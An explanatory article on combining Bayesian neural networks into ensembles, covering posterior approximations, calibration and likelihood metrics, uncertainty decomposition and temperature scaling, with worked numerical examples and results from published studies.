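# Ensembles of Bayesian neural networks: effect on uncertainty estimates and cost in compute

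## What does it mean to ensemble Bayesian neural networks?

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction. Training normally finds one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions made with many settings of them. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The two methods can be combined by making each member of the ensemble a BNN.

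BNNs and ensembles are both meant to produce uncertainty estimates that reflect how likely a network is to be wrong. A person is less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis if the network assigns it 95% confidence than if it reports high uncertainty. Both methods often reduce overconfidence, but it is much less clear that combining them helps more than using either one alone, or that any further improvement justifies the extra compute.

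### The posterior and the predictive average

Write $w$ for the weights, $D$ for the training data, $x$ for a new input and $y$ for its answer. A classifier with fixed weights outputs $p(y|x,w)$, a probability for each of $C$ classes. The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data and often just a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the fit to the data and gives the posterior:

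$$p(w|D) = \frac{p(D|w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that the usual classification loss plus weight decay (a penalty on large weights) equals the negative logarithm of the numerator in Bayes' rule, up to a constant. Ordinary training minimizes this sum, so a trained network sits at or near a local peak of the posterior. Researchers call this solution a MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate.

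The difference comes at prediction time. An ordinary network uses the one setting $\hat w$ that training found. A BNN uses every setting, weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw$$

This is the predictive average, also known as the Bayesian model average. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. The denominator $p(D)$ is itself an integral over all the weights, of which there may be millions, and a neural network's function is too complicated to solve either integral with a formula. Evaluating the integrals on a grid is also impractical, since ten values per weight would require $10^{100}$ evaluations for a network with only a hundred weights.

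So practitioners approximate twice. They replace the posterior with some distribution $q(w)$ that they can draw from, and they replace the integral with an average over $S$ weight samples:

$$p(y|x,D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y|x,w_s), \qquad w_s \sim q(w)$$

Drawing more samples shrinks the second error roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, but each sample requires another run of the network. More samples do not correct a poor $q$. In current practice, $S$ is often around 100. For example, *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses 100 weight samples for the BNN in its benchmark.

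A good $q$ is hard to find because the posterior of a neural network has many separate regions of high probability, called modes. Some modes are trivial copies of each other, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Other modes correspond to different functions that fit the training data about equally well, and these are the ones worth averaging over. Most computationally practical approximations describe only the region around a single trained solution.

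### Five approximations

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and trains those numbers in place of the weight. The aim is the $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, to the posterior. Up to a constant, that divergence equals

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D|w)]$$

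where the first term pulls $q$ towards the prior and the second rewards fit to the data. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to minimise it with ordinary backpropagation: draw random noise $\epsilon$, set $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, run the network, and pass the gradient back through that formula to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The method doubles the number of parameters. Its independence assumption is crude, since it cannot express that two weights should only move together.

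Monte Carlo dropout is much less work. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and practitioners normally disable it when the network goes into use. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept it on during prediction. They showed that dropout training approximately minimises a KL divergence to the posterior of a related statistical model, the deep Gaussian process, so averaging $S$ runs with different random masks counts as approximate Bayesian prediction. They also call the resulting distribution highly multimodal, because each column of weights either keeps its trained value or is set to zero. It is multimodal in that sense, but all the masks apply to the same trained set of weights, so *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) treats the method as an approximation of one posterior mode.

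The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network with weights $\hat w$. Near a peak, the log posterior is roughly quadratic, so a Gaussian with the same curvature can approximate the posterior, $q(w) = \mathcal N(w;\hat w, H^{-1})$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat w$. The more steeply the loss rises in a direction, the narrower the Gaussian is in that direction. For a million weights, $H$ would have $10^{12}$ entries. Last-layer Laplace avoids this by treating only the final layer as uncertain and keeping the earlier layers fixed. With 256 features and ten classes, that leaves 2,560 weights and a covariance matrix of about 6.6 million entries, which is easily manageable. Daxberger and colleagues stress that the fit needs no change to training and works even on a downloaded network. It also permits closed-form approximations to the prediction,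 without sampling.

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, comes from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. It continues training from a good solution with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights wander around the region instead of settling. The average of the visited weights, $w_{\mathrm{SWA}}$, becomes the mean of a Gaussian, and their scatter supplies the covariance. A full covariance matrix would again be far too large. SWAG stores a separate variance for each weight, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}$, plus the last $R$ deviations from the running mean as columns of a matrix $\hat D$, and draws a sample as

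$$w = w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

with $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard Gaussian noise. The second noise term moves many weights together, which mean-field variational inference cannot do.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is minus the log posterior and records where the particle goes, rather than fitting a formula to the posterior. In each iteration, as described in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), HMC draws a random momentum and uses the gradient to follow the motion for $L$ small "leapfrog" steps. It then accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ here means the change in total energy along the path, and otherwise returns to the starting point. Perfect simulation would leave the energy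 unchanged, so this acceptance test corrects for the error from using discrete steps. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces the first statistical use of HMC to his own work on neural networks in the 1990s.

If run long enough, HMC draws samples from the true posterior, so it is the reference for judging methods that need less compute. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on modern networks to provide such a reference, using hundreds of processors, which they did not intend as a practical method. In practice, though, the chains may not run long enough. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* classes HMC as a local sampler that explores one basin well but struggles to jump to the next. Izmailov and colleagues found the problem less severe on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs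 in ten classes, when they compared chains started from different random points. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a common convergence check, so the chains mostly agreed on predictions, even though some individual weights had clearly not mixed.

### Three constructions in one notation

Blundell and colleagues describe training their single BNN as training an infinite ensemble, since each draw of weights from $q$ gives another network. That usage is reasonable but likely to confuse. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, where an ensemble is a set of $K$ BNNs, each trained in a separate run from its own random start.

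With that settled, the rival methods differ only in the $q$ that they put into the predictive average. A single BNN uses one distribution, in most cases built around one trained solution:

$$q(w) = q_1(w)$$

A deep ensemble consists of $K$ ordinary networks with fixed weights $\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_K$. Its $q$ is a mixture of point masses, where $\delta$ puts all the probability on one setting:

$$q(w) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta(w-\hat w_k)$$

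A Bayesian ensemble replaces each point with a distribution around it:

$$q(w) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(w)$$

In a simplified picture, the posterior over a network's weights has many modes. An ordinary network is a single point at one mode, and a deep ensemble is one point at each of $K$ modes, with no information about the posterior's shape around them. A single BNN approximates the posterior around one mode, and a Bayesian ensemble of $K$ BNNs does this around $K$ modes. This picture slightly overstates the advantage of the Bayesian ensemble, because covering more of the posterior is useful only if it improves the predictions.

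The last two formulas follow *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), which calls the Bayesian ensemble a DE-BNN. Seligmann and colleagues write "MultiX" for an ensemble of models trained with method X. The best-known case is MultiSWAG, in which every $q_k$ is a SWAG Gaussian. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) proposed it in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*.

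A deep ensemble averages $K$ predictions, with no sampling error because each member has only one setting of the weights. A Bayesian ensemble averages its members' predictive averages, each estimated from a chosen number of weight samples. Jordahn and colleagues fix the total at $S=200$ and divide it evenly, so each member gets 100 samples in an ensemble of two and ten in an ensemble of twenty. Wilson and Izmailov take 20 samples from each member, so their total grows with $K$. The measured benefit of adding a member therefore means something slightly different in each case.

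Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the deep ensemble in its present form, as a tool for estimating uncertainty, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Researchers had long combined networks to raise accuracy, and the three tested whether this also gives good uncertainty estimates, comparing it with the approximate Bayesian methods of the day. Their method trains five networks by default, each on the whole training set with its own random initial weights and data shuffling, and averages the predicted probabilities with equal weight. They also tried bagging, in which each network trains on a random resample of the data, but this made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random initial weights already make the networks differ.

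Deep ensembles were proposed as an alternative to Bayesian methods. The argument was that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is right and averages over many only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble instead combines models into a more powerful one, which should help when no single model is right. Wilson and Izmailov disagreed, arguing that the members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and are trained toward the same posterior, so with enough data they would converge on one hypothesis, like a Bayesian average. They therefore regard a deep ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average, and often a better one than methods that are called Bayesian.

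Later work has largely adopted that reading, and the mixture notation depends on it. However, the equal weights $1/K$ do not reflect how much posterior probability each region holds; the members are wherever the optimiser stopped. Wilson and Izmailov accept this, but reply that the goal is an accurate predictive distribution, which does not require faithful posterior samples.

### Measuring calibration, fit and detection

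Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. This distinction is useful because the same ensemble can look good on one measure and mediocre on another.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often predictions are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) checks this by sorting test predictions into bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

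$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions land in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85. That bin adds $0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02$ to the total. A lower total is better, and zero is perfect. Seligmann and colleagues also report a version without the absolute value, which is negative for overconfident models and positive for underconfident ones. The sign matters for ensembles because averaging predictions that disagree lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the models are overconfident but worsens it if they are underconfident.

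On a test set with ten equally common classes, a useless model that always gives each class 10% has an ECE of zero, because it is 10% confident and right 10% of the time. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this problem because it depends on the probability given to the correct answer. It is the average of $-\log p(y_{\text{true}}|x)$. In natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives an NLL of 0.105, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues chose NLL because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Some papers flip the sign and report log predictive density, where higher is better. NLL combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so a change in NLL could come from either.

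Both of these need correct labels. A test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead checks whether the model gives higher uncertainty scores to OOD inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain, than to familiar ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a badly calibrated model can have an excellent AUROC.

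AUROC also depends heavily on which data count as unfamiliar, so a score from one set-up is a poor guide to the score in another. Jordahn and colleagues test CIFAR-10 models on photographs of house numbers and, separately, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues instead hold back three of the CIFAR-10 classes.

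### Splitting uncertainty in two

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous, as with a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the model was trained on too little of the relevant kind of data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. In principle, epistemic uncertainty is the kind to use for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

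A single fixed network offers no means of telling them apart, because it gives only one probability per class. A set of weight samples does, since the samples can disagree. The standard split uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. Let $p_1,\dots,p_S$ be the predictions of the $S$ weight samples and $\bar p$ their mean. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1S\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac1S\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

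The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the answer from knowing the right weights. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) is an early statement of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for BNNs.

If one member of a two-member ensemble gives the first of two classes probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so 0.469 bits of the total are aleatoric and the remaining 0.531 are epistemic. If both members instead give 0.5, the mean and the total entropy are unchanged, but all of the entropy is aleatoric. ECE and NLL cannot distinguish the two cases because both use only the mean.

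In a Bayesian ensemble, the epistemic part divides further into disagreement between members and disagreement among the weight samples within each member. Suppose the first member is a BNN with two samples that give 0.98 and 0.82, and the second has samples that give 0.02 and 0.18. The member averages are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the total is still 1 bit. The average entropy of the four samples is 0.411 bits, so the epistemic part rises to 0.589 bits, with 0.531 from disagreement between members, as before, and 0.058 from disagreement within them. A deep ensemble has only the between-member component, and a single BNN has only the within-member component. These numbers are invented, and the within-member component need not be the smaller one, but the example shows where making each member Bayesian could add to the uncertainty estimate.

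The split has drawn a fair amount of criticism. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) objects, among other things, that mutual information is not maximal under complete ignorance. It favours splitting the variance of each class instead. In the example with members at 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic.

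Christensen and colleagues show that with $N$ predictions the epistemic part cannot exceed the logarithm of $N$ or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Five ordinary networks facing a thousand classes can therefore show at most 2.3 bits of disagreement, while total entropy can reach almost 10 bits. Estimates from few samples also tend to be too low, so a low epistemic score from a small ensemble is weak evidence that the input is familiar. When the aleatoric part is below $1/N$ bits (0.2 bits for five members), the two parts constrain each other and no longer behave as separate quantities. In their experiments with networks of increasing size, the aleatoric part was often better at OOD detection than the epistemic part, contrary to the theory behind the names.

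### Two comparisons

"Do Bayesian ensembles work better?" has two meanings, and the answers need not agree.

Comparing a Bayesian ensemble with a single BNN tests whether several modes are better than one, since the type of $q_k$ stays the same while the number of members goes from one to $K$. Comparing it with a deep ensemble tests whether a distribution around each solution is better than a point, since both ensembles contain $K$ separately trained networks.

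A Bayesian ensemble that beats a single BNN does not necessarily beat an ensemble of $K$ ordinary networks. Even a large gain over the single BNN might come purely from having several members, in which case $K$ ordinary networks would have given the same gain without Bayesian inference.

The second comparison is also harder to interpret when the members use SWAG, because SWAG both adds spread and moves the centre from the original solution $\hat w_k$ to the average $w_{\mathrm{SWA}}$. If MultiSWAG then beats a deep ensemble, the improvement may come from the better centre. Jordahn and colleagues therefore include an ensemble that uses the SWA averages alone as fixed weights, which differs from MultiSWAG only in the spread.

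## Why should averaging several networks improve uncertainty estimates, and when can it make them worse?

Averaging changes a prediction only where the networks disagree. If five networks all give "cat" a probability of 0.97, their average is also 0.97, and four of the networks used compute without changing the prediction. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how much separately trained networks differ.

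### Where the disagreement comes from

Networks that fit the training data must give roughly the same predictions where the data are dense, but they can differ where the data are sparse. Many functions fit equally well there, and the random initialization largely determines which one training finds.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained convolutional networks from several random starts, mostly on CIFAR-10, and counted how often two trained networks predicted different labels. Networks from different starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors, and all pairs disagreed about equally often. Checkpoints from a single training run disagreed far less.

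They also sampled networks from around one trained solution, using methods that imitate single-mode approximations. Some samples were far from the solution in weight space but made similar predictions. The contrast with independent runs grew as the inputs became less familiar. For house-number photographs, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, they drew five networks with each method and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions, which is the epistemic part of the entropy split up to a constant factor. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.155 for steps in random directions from one solution. A Gaussian that moves weights together gave 0.087, and one with a separate variance for each weight gave 0.034.

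These neighbourhoods surrounded ordinary trained networks, and the comparison included neither HMC nor a network trained by variational inference. It therefore shows that a local Gaussian adds little variety, but doesn't establish that Bayesian averaging in general lacks variety. Fort and colleagues also tested one sampler designed to visit several modes in a single run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. Its samples were less diverse than networks from independent runs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Sampling around each member of an ensemble improved results somewhat further, though less when the members had already converged to good solutions.

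The networks also have to separate early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes ensemble members as reliably reaching different basins of the loss. But runs that share the first part of training and then differ only in data order can end up joined by a straight line of low loss.

### A guarantee for likelihood

Let $p_k$ be the probability that member $k$ gives to the true answer for some input. The function $-\log p$ is convex: its graph curves upward, so a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below it. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality puts the value at an average no higher than the average of the values:

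$$-\log\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\Bigr)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl(-\log p_k\bigr)$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss on this input, and the right side is the average loss of its members. The inequality holds for every input, so an ensemble's NLL on a test set is never higher than the average NLL of its members, whatever the data or the architecture.

Suppose one member assigns the true answer a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1. Their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of only 0.693. Log loss penalises confident mistakes so heavily that averaging the predictions reduces the second member's loss by far more than it increases the first's.

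The two sides are equal only if all members give the true answer the same probability. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, call the difference between the two sides the ambiguity. For NLL, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the $p_k$ to their geometric mean, and it grows as the members disagree more about the probability of the true answer.

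The guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member, so the ensemble can still be worse than its best member. If one network always gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.5, the ensemble's NLL is 0.357, which is better than the average of 0.399 but much worse than the better network's 0.105. The inequality also applies to the weight samples of a single BNN, so it does not show whether several modes are better than one. That depends on how much the networks disagree and how good each of them is.

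### Why calibration has no such guarantee

A classifier's confidence is the probability of its top class. For any input, the ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to the ensemble's top class. No member gives that class a higher probability than it gives its own top class, so the ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. Averaging also usually raises accuracy, so calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble, one whose accuracy is higher than its average confidence.

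Averaging can make calibration worse while improving NLL, as a small example shows. Suppose two networks choose between two equally common classes. Each gives its preferred class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so each has an ECE of 0. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the true class.

Both are right in $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of cases and both are wrong in $0.2^2 = 4\%$. They therefore agree in 68% of cases and are then right $64/68 = 94\%$ of the time, yet their average is still 0.8. In the other 32% they disagree, the average is 0.5, and a coin toss between the classes is right half the time, as it should be. The results are:

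- NLL falls from 0.500 to 0.429.
- ECE rises from 0 to $0.68 \times (0.941 - 0.8) = 0.096$.
- Accuracy stays at 80%.

Averaging is the wrong way to combine independent evidence. If two networks each give an outcome a probability of 0.8, their average is also 0.8. But 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and with even prior odds, two independent pieces of evidence of that strength give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941. This example is extreme because real ensemble members learn from the same data and share many errors, but the effect generally goes in the same direction.

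Forecasters call an average of probability forecasts a linear pool, an idea that the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces back to at least 1961. The review reports that pooling calibrated forecasts can give a poorly calibrated result, while pooling overconfident ones can improve calibration. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) quantifies the effect on calibrated forecasts for a family of scores. The pool's underconfidence is twice the forecasts' expected disagreement, and the same disagreement improves the pool's score.

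The example can be checked against this with the Brier score, which for two classes is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the true answer. Averaging lowers the score from 0.160 to 0.131, an improvement of 0.029. If the averaged probabilities were correct, the expected score would be 0.189. The actual score is better than that by 0.058, twice the improvement from averaging. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) derived the same relation for two-class networks in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. The better scores and the underconfidence thus have the same cause, and removing the underconfidence while keeping the better scores takes an extra correction.

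Wu and Gales (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* by considering accuracy. Suppose each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, as it must if its ECE is zero. The ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed that of its members, which equals their average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must therefore be underconfident. For example, if calibrated members average 71% accuracy and their ensemble reaches 78%, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least seven percentage points, and its ECE must be at least that large.

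### What happens with real networks

The usual correction is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before they are turned into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more confident. For a single network, the top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

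Rahaman and Thiery used it to control whether the members of an ensemble were calibrated or overconfident. They trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 and compared five ways of predicting. ECE is in percent here, so 9.8 means 0.098.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
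| Single networks, each rescaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the rescaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, rescaled after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

The unscaled networks were overconfident, and averaging them reduced ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. Most early studies of deep ensembles also averaged unscaled networks, which may explain why ensembles gained a reputation for good calibration. When each network had its own fitted temperature, averaging raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. NLL still improved, which follows from Jensen's inequality.

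Single rescaled networks have the lowest ECE in the table, so an ensemble is unnecessary if low ECE is the only goal. The advantage of an ensemble is in accuracy and NLL. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this advantage narrows when the members are properly calibrated. In the table, the NLL gap between one network and an ensemble shrinks only from 0.39 without rescaling to 0.30 when both have a fitted temperature.

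Some training methods make networks underconfident even before they are averaged. Mixup, a form of data augmentation, blends pairs of training images and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. Rahaman and Thiery trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where overfitting is severe. Mixup cut a single network's ECE from 20.7% to 7.0%, but averaging 30 such networks raised it to 13.9%, although NLL fell from 1.03 to 0.96. In a test of ensemble size, most of the increase came with the first four networks, as ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen.

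Averaging can also worsen calibration for Bayesian methods. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging individual models raised ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for Monte Carlo dropout. A Bayesian ensemble averages twice, and either step can make it underconfident. Later comparisons also found that ECE rose with ensemble size on CIFAR-100 and that ensembles were underconfident on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic changes between training and test data.

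*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports the same interaction with plentiful data and a stronger network, a Wide ResNet. For deep ensembles of four on CIFAR-100, mixup raised accuracy from 82.7% to 83.9% but also raised ECE from 2.1% to 9.4%. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 0.8% to 6.2%. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues attribute this to mixup's soft labels, which teach a network to be less confident even about training images it classifies correctly. Label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability to the other classes, had the same effect, especially when the smoothing was strong.

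That explanation looks incomplete. AugMix distorts images but leaves their labels unchanged, so under that explanation it should not worsen calibration. ECE did fall slightly on CIFAR-10, but the deep ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-100 still rose to 5.1%. Wen and colleagues also tried using mixup only for classes on which the network was currently overconfident. This lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.4% to 5.2%, still more than double the ECE without mixup.

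The result reversed on corrupted images. Blur, noise and similar damage make networks overconfident, so lowering their confidence helps. Mixup lowered the deep ensemble's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 13.8% to 8.9%. But corruption does not always cause enough overconfidence to offset the lowered confidence. When Rahaman and Thiery tested their mixup networks, trained on 1,000 images, on noisy CIFAR-10, averaging raised ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%.

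### Rescale after averaging

In the example with two networks, each member is already calibrated, so fitting a temperature to each one gives $T=1$ and changes nothing. Fitting a temperature to the averaged prediction gives $T=0.5$, which turns 0.8 into 0.941 and leaves 0.5 alone. ECE drops to zero and NLL falls further, from 0.429 to 0.374. Rahaman and Thiery call this method pool-then-calibrate, and it gave an ECE of 3.4% in the table above and 3.3% for the 30 mixup networks. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so the averages needed sharpening.

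The temperature must be right for the ensemble. One can also apply a shared temperature to each member before averaging, as long as one chooses the temperature that gives the best average. The members then become slightly overconfident, and averaging cancels the excess. Rahaman and Thiery found that the two methods work about equally well. Rescaling after averaging is simpler and cannot change the ensemble's top class. Statisticians had already developed a similar remedy. The beta-transformed linear pool in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) averages the forecasts and then applies an adjustable curve to the result.

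Rescaling after averaging can bring only a small benefit. Wu and Gales tested it on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of four architectures. It reduced ECE from 11.6% to 2.2% for LeNet, an old and weak network, and from 3.2% to 1.8% for a Wide ResNet. It made no difference for one DenseNet, because the ensemble already had an ECE of 1.6%. For another DenseNet, it worsened NLL from 0.670 to 0.685, because they had chosen the temperature to minimise ECE. Choosing the temperature that minimises NLL on the held-out data is safer.

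Recent tests mostly support the rule. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared individual and joint temperatures in ensembles of four or eight networks, on images, molecular graphs, tabular data and news articles. On CIFAR-10, fitting a temperature to each member separately improved the members but worsened the ensemble. A joint temperature improved ECE on three of the four tasks, often modestly, but could worsen it for the graph network, which had only 3,288 training examples. Applying a joint temperature before or after averaging gave almost identical results, though that check used one random seed.

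Their results suggest a way to avoid the problem during training. Early stopping normally ends each network's training when its own validation loss stops improving. They instead stopped all members together, when the ensemble's loss stopped improving. The members trained for longer and generally became worse calibrated, but the ensemble had lower error and NLL. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further improvement. This makes sense if averaging lowers confidence enough that the members don't need to be well calibrated individually.

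*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that deep ensembles were underconfident when forecasting the El Niño climate cycle. It gives the same explanation, that averaging raises accuracy and uncertainty together, and extends it to variational inference and Bayesian ensembles. Temperature scaling after averaging corrected the underconfidence there too.

A single temperature $T$ either sharpens all predictions or softens them all, so no value of $T$ is right everywhere if an ensemble is too cautious near its training data and too confident far away. Rahaman and Thiery saw overconfidence grow with distance from the training set, with or without strong mixup.

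Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, address this with two constants. Let $f_k$ be the logits of member $k$ and $\bar f$ the mean of the members' logits. The prediction is

$$\bar p = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_k}{c_1}\right)$$

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature. The constant $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the members' disagreement around their mean, and setting it to 1 gives back joint temperature scaling. Stretching has little effect where the members already agree and a large effect where they do not, so it can add uncertainty far from the data while $c_1$ removes it nearby. A search over held-out data picks the pair with the lowest NLL.

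Heiss and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks. Temperature scaling after averaging improved NLL but rarely improved other metrics. The two-constant version reduced NLL by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. On most of the text datasets, five models using this version beat 50 models using a single temperature, which reduces compute at prediction time tenfold and adds only a few minutes of processor time. The held-out sets were fairly large, however. Heiss and colleagues expect the method to extend to BNNs but did not test it on them.

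A correction fitted on familiar data may also fail on shifted data. Wen and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE on the ordinary test set but not on corrupted images.

### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Temperature scaling fits a single number in minutes and can change NLL this much, so a comparison without it may mostly measure which method happened to start near a good temperature. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, showed that scaling can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they gave each member of a deep ensemble a differently cropped or flipped copy of the test image. Accuracy was better than with the unaltered image, but NLL was worse. After temperature scaling, NLL was also better with the altered copies.

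They therefore compare methods by log-likelihood, with each method at its best temperature. To avoid fitting and testing on the same images, they randomly split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half, score the method on the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this five times and average the scores. Compared this way, Bayesian methods lost much of their apparent advantage over ordinary single networks. On several architectures, an ordinary network matched variational inference, dropout and a Laplace approximation.

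They advise against ranking methods by ECE because it is a biased estimate of the true calibration error, and the bias differs between models. Under a refined version of ECE, the ranking of the same methods changed with the number of bins and with a cut-off for small probabilities.

To make the remaining differences easier to interpret, Ashukha and colleagues asked how many ordinary networks a deep ensemble would need to match each method. Methods that stay around one mode levelled off quickly, and dozens of their weight samples often performed only as well as a few independently trained networks. SWAG did better than dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation, but deep ensembles did best for any fixed number of network runs at prediction time. The study used only test images of the same kind as the training data. The main comparison leaves out training time, but another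 in an appendix includes it.

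## Does an ensemble of Bayesian networks beat a single one?

On image tasks, an ensemble of BNNs is nearly always more accurate than one of its members and usually has a lower NLL. It is better calibrated than its members if they are overconfident, as they mostly are on shifted data, and worse calibrated if they are not. It is less clear whether an ensemble is better at picking out the predictions a person should check.

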